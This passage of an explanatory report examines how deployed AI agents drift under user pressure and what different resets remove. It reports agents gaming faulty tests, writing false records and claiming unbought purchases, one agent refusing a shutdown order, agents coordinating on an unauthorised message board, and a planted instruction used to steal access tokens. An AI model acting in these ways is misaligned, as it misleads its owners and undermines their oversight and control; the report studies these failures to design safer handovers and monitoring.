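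Users pressed harder as these conversations went on, so the result doesn't show whether length or pressure caused the failures. The failures also grew more serious over time, so if the judge tended to cite the worst sentence, it may have passed over milder lapses earlier.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared single medical questions with longer exchanges. When users offered no evidence, models gave in to them in 1.99% of single-question trials and 8.69% of longer ones. Invented sources raised the single-question rate to as much as 3.08% but lowered the rate in longer exchanges to as little as 5.67%. Persistence swayed the models more than invented sources did, though they still held firm in more than nine out of ten exchanges.

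One explanation is dilution. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that the owner's instructions count for less as the conversation grows. A 500-word set of instructions is a third of the text after 1,000 words of conversation and about 1% after 50,000. Models don't weigh text simply by its length, so these shares are only a rough guide to the instructions' influence. The best-known early evidence came from an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, which drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

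In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar drift in the internal activity of three openly available models. They compared each model's activity while it played as many as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, with its activity during its normal behaviour as an assistant. They used the difference to measure how far a model had moved from its usual role.

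They then had other models act as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual role when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A model far from its usual role was more likely to comply with a harmful request. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

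But this drift seems to be easy to reverse, unlike the friendships an inspector makes at a plant. The model was mostly responding to what the user had just written. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, though only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In another conversation, a user had made Qwen 3 32B play a criminal, and a run of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back towards its usual role. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

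### Taking over another agent's record

Earlier agents drifted from their goals under pressure more easily than recent ones. In the simulated stock market of *Technical Report* (2025), every agent tested drifted further from its goal after spending longer on a temporary one. Menon and colleagues reused that market and told an agent to maximise a fund's profit over 30 steps, while messages and news pushed it to favour low emissions. They scored drift from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the money in the wrong companies.

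GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted. The seven newer ones showed almost no drift over the 30 steps.

The researchers then gave the newer models the full record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash copied its behaviour and drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering generally identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

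The Argentine loan officers who took over a colleague's borrowers had a reason to expose the colleague's mistakes, but a model that continues an earlier record has none unless its instructions or training give it one. The model may also treat the earlier decisions as a guide to what the owner wants.

Menon and colleagues also tested a change of owner. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The edit was made at the top of the record and not announced, so the models that kept pursuing profit may have missed it rather than stuck to the old goal.

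Each trading experiment used only ten random variations of the market, and results for the same model often differed from run to run. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room gave only preliminary support, and the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

### What the agent writes down

Notes carry one session's influence into the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how chat assistants commonly extract statements about the user from a conversation, such as that she is vegetarian, and save them as text. At the start of the next conversation, the system places these notes alongside the owner's instructions, so a user's opinion can end up next to the rules meant to govern how the assistant treats her.

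The researchers tested 18 models on 200 questions with objective answers, each paired with stored notes about the user's beliefs or identity. Each model answered every question three times and failed a question if it deferred to the notes in at least one answer. The median failure rate was about 98%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%.

Counting the worst of three answers makes these rates look higher than a user would find them. If each answer to a question has a chance *p* of failing, at least one of three fails with probability

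1 − (1 − *p*)³

A rate of 59% over three answers is therefore consistent with an average *p* from 26%, if the model is equally likely to fail on every question, to 59%, if it always fails on some questions and never on others. For the median model, the range is about 72% to 98%.

The researchers also used an automated search to find notes and questions that made models fail, then kept those that made other models fail too. Because the search selected for failures, the results show how badly notes can mislead a model but are much weaker evidence of how often they do. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, so the notes caused much of the problem. Models that used helpful notes well could still be misled. Gemini 3 Pro used such notes correctly in 96% of a separate set of cases but failed on all 200 of the questions about beliefs.

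Some of the notes recorded that the user was an expert. Models deferred to this claimed expertise in 92% of cases on average, although nothing in a note shows whether the claim is true. A user could exploit this by planting a false entry. However, the study covered only chat assistants, and the researchers left agents that use tools to future work.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

The best-documented case of an agent giving way to the people around it is a shop run by Claude Sonnet 3.7. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the AI safety company Andon Labs had the model run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes on things like cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

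Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make it misbehave almost as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items, but customers persuaded it to give them discount codes, lower prices after the fact and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee's joke about such a cube had started a craze for metal objects, which Claudius sold below cost, and the shop lost money.

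Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes after an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount. Within days it was offering codes again. This could be a sign of capture, but Claudius may also have forgotten its plan. Anthropic listed learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase.

Claudius also wrote a false entry in its notes. On 31 March it described a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs named Sarah, and the next day it claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. According to the entry, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It repeated this story to staff and went back to work. Nobody planted the entry, and Anthropic does not know what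 set off the episode.

### Later phases

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop largely stopped having money-losing weeks.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose duties included approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests to go easy on a customer and approved about eight times as many. Much of the generosity shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled.

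Anthropic noted that Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, shared many of its blind spots. A supervisor that is another copy of the same model adds much less than a nuclear inspector's new supervisor, who at least brings a different person's judgement.

Customers kept finding ways round the agent. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to give the manager a particular name. Claudius accepted the claim and, after further prompting, announced that another employee had been elected as the real chief executive. The project's organisers had to take back control. Claudius also offered a customer a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire. It had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check each purchase, which limited the cost of its mistakes.

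Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, much of what happened in the shop came from a fault that every copy shares, and the customers only discovered it. Two different models showed the fault in the second phase, as did the manager, which supports this explanation. Some habits did come from particular customers. For example, staff persuaded Claudius to end every message with an emoji. Anthropic did not report testing a fresh copy on the same requests, so it is unclear how much the months in the shop added to the problems.

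The improvement is also hard to attribute. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and its staff grew tired of asking for discounts, so the agent may have improved, or customers may have put less pressure on it.

By mid-2026 Andon Labs had agents running shops and cafés. At its San Francisco store, an agent hired two workers, although Andon Labs formally employs them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, as saying he doesn't think humans could do much better at running the machine, a claim he has an obvious interest in making.

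A trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine gave more mixed results. An agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference, rejected a forged letter claiming official approval for a request. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. It may have refused because a customer had no right to give that order, or it may be that it would resist an owner too. But it recorded items as bought when they had not been, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. False entries were therefore still a problem a year after the first shop, even for an agent that was harder to fool.

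### When agents influence one another

Other AI agents, as well as people, can capture a deployed agent. Claudius and Cash sometimes wrote to each other all night, and their messages moved from sales to "eternal transcendence" without any customer asking for it. Anthropic largely stopped this with firmer instructions.

Agents can also influence one another through text they all read. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in an evaluation coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, put their number at about 1,200. Such a board can outlast the agents that write on it, so new agents may pick up the group's habits before they have done any work.

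### What nobody has measured

Hardly any published study follows one agent in one post for weeks. The conversations in *FIGS* had five user messages, and those in Lu and colleagues' study had at most 15 turns. *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns, adapting each challenge to the model's last reply, and describes behaviour under longer pressure of this kind as underexplored.

Jain and colleagues used two weeks of real conversations between the students and GPT 4.1 Mini, which the other models read afterwards. The study therefore shows how a model reacts to a long conversation history it took no part in, but not how an agent and a user adapt to each other or whether users learn which requests work.

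Simulations add another difficulty because the user is often another model and the money is imaginary. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the more recent ones often resisted better. Tests before release may miss problems that appear only during long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

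A better study would put several copies of one agent in similar posts for a few months. Some would keep the same customers, and others would get new ones every week. The researchers would regularly give all of them, and a fresh copy, the same requests. If the agents with regular customers drifted furthest from the fresh copy, familiarity with those customers would be the likely cause. If all of them drifted equally, the cause would more likely be time in the post or accumulated notes, and changing the customers would not help.

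## What each kind of reset removes from an AI agent

If an agent has drifted, its owner can change its customers, clear its context, cap its sessions, clean out its notes, withdraw its passwords, or give its work to a fresh instance or a different model. Unlike a ministry, which replaces the whole person when it moves an official, the owner can replace one part of an agent and keep the rest. Each reset therefore removes only the attachments stored in the part it changes.

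### Clearing the context

Clearing the context removes everything users have said in the session. It also removes the agent's own earlier decisions, which can cause mistakes even without pressure from a user. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a model decided which items in a queue to release. After correctly releasing one item, it was more likely to release a similar-looking restricted item. Deleting the earlier decision from the record removed some or most of this effect. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of the effect without a reset.

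Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much a fresh start reduces cheating by coding agents. Each problem had one faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents first saw a record of a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. The notes therefore carried over about a fifth of the extra cheating, though the seven-point difference between 39% and 32% could be chance.

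This reset leaves shared files in place. In Vaid's other experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in the team's record, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. A fresh instance that opens the same record is exposed to the same cheat.

### What a summary keeps

Agents on long jobs rarely get a completely clean start. When the context is nearly full, most popular coding agents have the model summarise the session and continue from the summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate.

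Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what these summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or basing their version on the original's code. These three rules appeared only in the first message. Although the prompt asked the model to preserve constraints, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule never came back. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

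The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can recover the first kind by looking at its files, but a prohibition usually appears only in the conversation. The agent is then like a new magistrate whose predecessor told him about the pending requests but not about what Beijing has banned.

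The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so lost rules did not start it. An owner can also avoid much of the loss by putting rules in the standing instructions, which the tool in this study carried into each new context alongside the summary.

The effect on the work varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well with early summaries as with later ones. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when it summarised after 160,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and about 0.60 when it waited for 260,000 or more. The researchers used only three papers, with two runs of each. Another study, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), found that agents working from a summary more often kept going after they should have stopped.

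### Capping session length

A cap on session length is the agent's version of fixed tenure. It limits how much context can build up before it is cleared, which helps against slow drift but doesn't stop a user from winning the agent over with a first message.

It also increases the number of handovers. In the study by Salle and colleagues, the GPT models summarised 15 to 28 times per run with the lowest limit, and at most about twice with the highest. Each extra summary could omit a rule.

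Developers have tried to make handovers safer by having agents leave better files. In an early system that Anthropic built, one agent broke a project into a list of tasks. A second completed one feature at a time and left files for the next session. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the company's advice, an agent may run out of context halfway through a feature and leave it undocumented, or a later instance may see the progress so far and declare the whole project finished.

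People and AI agents can change their behaviour as a known limit approaches. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work early as it neared what it believed was its context limit. Summarising its history did not solve this, because the same agent carried on with the shortened version. Starting a fresh agent with a structured handover did, but this added computing, delay and complexity. The Indian loan officers also did worse work as their departure approached, though they had their own credit for the work to think about.

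Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic dropped the resets. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight" for that model. Anthropic's concern was unfinished work, though, so an owner who worries about customers winning the agent over may still want short sessions, even if the model no longer needs them to finish its work.

### Erasing or reviewing memory

Erasing an agent's notes removes the opinions, promises and false entries that one session passes to the next. It also destroys everything useful the agent has learned, which may be a great deal. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Harvey, a legal software company, completed about six times as many tasks once they could remember lessons between sessions. The figure comes from Harvey's own tests and was published in a product announcement, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

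An owner can review the notes instead. Anthropic offers a scheduled process, called dreaming, that reads past sessions, looks for patterns such as preferences a whole team shares, and rewrites the notes. The developer can approve each change or let the process apply them automatically. In the office shop that Claude ran, nearly every customer wanted discounts, and an automatic review might have recorded that preference as a lesson.

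A stricter approach sorts notes by where they came from. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent reading a summary can't tell its earlier plans from facts it discovered. The method splits the summary into entries, checks each against the outputs of the agent's tools and deletes those that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations. It would probably keep "this customer ordered three cubes" and delete "this customer deserves a discount". A customer's lie could still pass if it reached the agent through a tool, such as an e-mail inbox.

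The owner can also decide who may write to the memory stores. According to *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of independent notes on Anthropic's service, agents can change their memory stores by default, so an outsider could plant text that later sessions would trust. Making reference material read-only prevents this.

### Renewing access rights

Withdrawing an agent's passwords or spending powers limits the damage it can do but does not remove any attachment it has formed. However, somebody then has to decide again what the agent needs, and the work stops if a permission lapses halfway through a job.

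Resetting an agent's credentials matters most when they have already leaked. In an early version of Anthropic's service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as its access tokens, which work like passwords. An attacker only had to plant an instruction that persuaded Claude to read the tokens. With them, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Clearing the original agent's context would not have cancelled the tokens.

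Anthropic moved access tokens to a vault outside the agent's reach. A separate program now fetches the token and makes the request, so the agent can use a service without holding the token itself. An owner can then withdraw access without disturbing the rest of the agent's work.

### Giving the case to a fresh instance

A fresh instance is technically the same as the old agent with an empty context. The difference is that the owner asks it to examine the earlier work instead of continuing it.

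Models judge work much more strictly in a new context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and risky actions, presented either as the model's own earlier output in the same conversation or by a user in a new one. Models were more lenient in the same conversation. In one test, they were five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious planted instruction. Their ability to separate working code from broken code fell from 0.99 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

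Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code barely changed its ratings. The leniency depended on where the work appeared, so starting a new conversation removes most of it. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions with many steps.

Another kind of leniency, a model's bias toward its own work, survives because it comes with the weights. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models grade work against criteria a computer could check. On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest Qwen model showed no clear bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares small numbers of errors. On a simpler instruction-following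 test, only two of the twelve models were clearly biased.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a model from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model acting as judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for answers from the same family of models. Where the bias occurs, a simple explanation is that a model that misreads a requirement when writing code will often misread it again when checking the code.

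Anthropic's own account fits this. When it had a separate agent check the work, that agent at first found real faults, argued that they didn't matter and approved the work. Making the checker strict took several rounds of rewriting its instructions, though this was easier than making the worker critical of itself. In one comparison, a system with a planner, a worker and a checker cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a video game that worked, while the single agent's did not.

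### Giving the case to a different model

Replacing the model removes the tendencies that every copy of the old model shares. The notes, files, passwords and customers stay, and the new model has to detect any problems with them.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) includes a group of tasks in which a model took over from a weaker one that had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, the model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. The pass rate of five leading models fell from 97% when nothing was wrong to 81% on these tasks. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98%, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%. The researchers counted only tasks that a model could solve alone, so lack of skill does not explain the failures.

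Opus 5.5 had done much better in Vaid's experiments, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Refusing to copy a visible fault is easier than finding and repairing one in inherited work.

A different model may also be worse at writing or reading a handover. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries in the study by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6's score did not fall measurably, perhaps because it came from the same developer as Haiku.

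An owner can also ask several models at once. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

| Reset | Nearest human counterpart | What it removes | What survives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the context | A new post-holder who inherits the files | Pressure and precedents from the session | Notes, shared files, weights | Lost rules, repeated work |
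| Capping session length | Fixed tenure | Slow build-up within a session | Capture by a first message | More handovers |
| Erasing or reviewing memory | Checking the books at handover | Recorded opinions, promises and errors | Weights, shared files, access | Lost lessons, or time to review |
| Renewing access rights | Taking back keys and signing powers | The means to give things away | The attachment itself | Interrupted work |
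| Fresh instance | A new partner from the same audit firm | Leniency towards its own conversation | Blind spots in the weights | A second run, and a checker that needs adjusting |
| Different model | A new audit firm | Habits that all copies share | Notes, files, customers | Retesting, poorer handovers |

### Where the comparison fails

A new magistrate was a different man from the last and might refuse what his predecessor had accepted. Replacing one AI instance with another that has the same weights is more like sending the same man back with no memory of the county. If a customer finds wording that gets a discount from one instance, it will probably work on the next. The new instance may also judge its predecessor's decisions reasonable, because it would have made them itself.

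Instances do not normally appear to defend each other out of self-interest, though. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), ordinary models judged an identical copy to be themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Variants that identified as something existing in many copies did recognise a copy as themselves, and they favoured making more. The way a developer describes a model to itself may therefore affect whether its instances defend each other.

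An agent also has no house, children or pension, so rotation causes none of the hardship that made nuclear inspectors resign. But it has no career to protect either, so it lacks the motive that made the Argentine loan officers report bad loans before a successor arrived. Resets can therefore expose what an earlier instance did, but the prospect of a reset probably won't make an instance more honest.

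An AI agent's knowledge is much easier to pass on than that of a departing loan officer, who cannot hand over ten years of impressions. The agent's owner can copy every word it has read or written, but the same text can also pass on the attachment the reset is meant to remove.

### Traits that pass through text

Training a new model on a predecessor's notes changes the model's weights and can pass on traits that no reader would find in the text. An instance that only reads the notes keeps the same weights.

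Cloud and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They prompted one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers. A model prompted to love an animal paraphrased the sentences, and training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

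Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. The title of the paper on LoRA, a method of further training that needs relatively little computing power, attributes the effect to that method. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits pass most consistently between models derived from the same original, though newer work has found transfer between models with different originals. A developer who trains the next version on an old agent's conversations runs this risk even after checking the text for bias, while an owner who only gives notes to a fresh instance avoids it.

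### How long a session should last

The earlier formula for the best length of a posting, √(2*K*/*h*), works in hours as well as years. Suppose that a handover takes an agent five minutes, so *K* is 1/12 of an hour, and that the harm from drift grows by 2% of the agent's output for each hour of a session. Both figures are made up. The best session is then about 2.9 hours, and the combined loss from handovers and drift is about 6% of output.

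This assumes that every session starts clean. If the notes pass on a share *s* of the harm present at the end of a session, the harm at the start of each session, *x*, settles where

*x* = *s*(*x* + *hT*), which gives *x* = *shT*/(1 − *s*)

With sessions still 2.9 hours long, the total loss becomes:

| Share of harm the notes pass on | Total loss of output |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| One fifth | 7% |
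| Half | 12% |
| Nine tenths | 58% |

If the notes pass on everything, the harm builds up as if the agent had never been reset, and each handover only makes things worse. Vaid's figures suggest that notes pass on a fifth, which would do little damage, but those figures come from short programming tasks, where notes had little reason to record a customer's wishes.

Handovers can also take more computation. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that runs with summaries made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls as runs without them. Summaries also got some of the weaker agents stuck in repetitive loops, although GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher with them on one test. An owner should measure *K* for a particular agent before choosing a very short session.

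### Who holds the power to reset

The power to reset an agent can be captured, as the power to transfer officials was in India. If customers hold it, they can try a request on one instance after another, and none will remember the earlier refusals. If a fresh instance grants a forbidden request one time in 50 and the attempts are independent, a customer who opens 50 new sessions has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The owner can prevent this by counting attempts across sessions.

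The agent shouldn't control its resets alone either. Usually, the model that did the work also writes the summary, like a cashier who briefs her own substitute. A manager running on the same model is a weak alternative, since the one in Anthropic's shop often approved lenient treatment. The owner or someone who answers to him should decide what to reset. If he rents the model, he can reset everything except the weights, which only the developer can change.

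Resets can also hide the problem they are meant to solve. If a shop owner clears an agent's context every evening, the same customer can wear down a fresh instance each day, and the owner may notice only that the shop is losing a little money.

He can avoid this by keeping a log while clearing the agent's working state. Anthropic's service records every event of a session in a log outside the model's context, where new entries never overwrite old ones. The company built the log so that an agent could recover from a crash or look up details left out of a summary, but an owner could also use it to find when an agent's answers began to change. He could then give the same request to a fresh instance and compare the answers.

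The working agent should see only the log entries it needs. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, so a new instance that reads a full history of past mistakes could learn how to make them.
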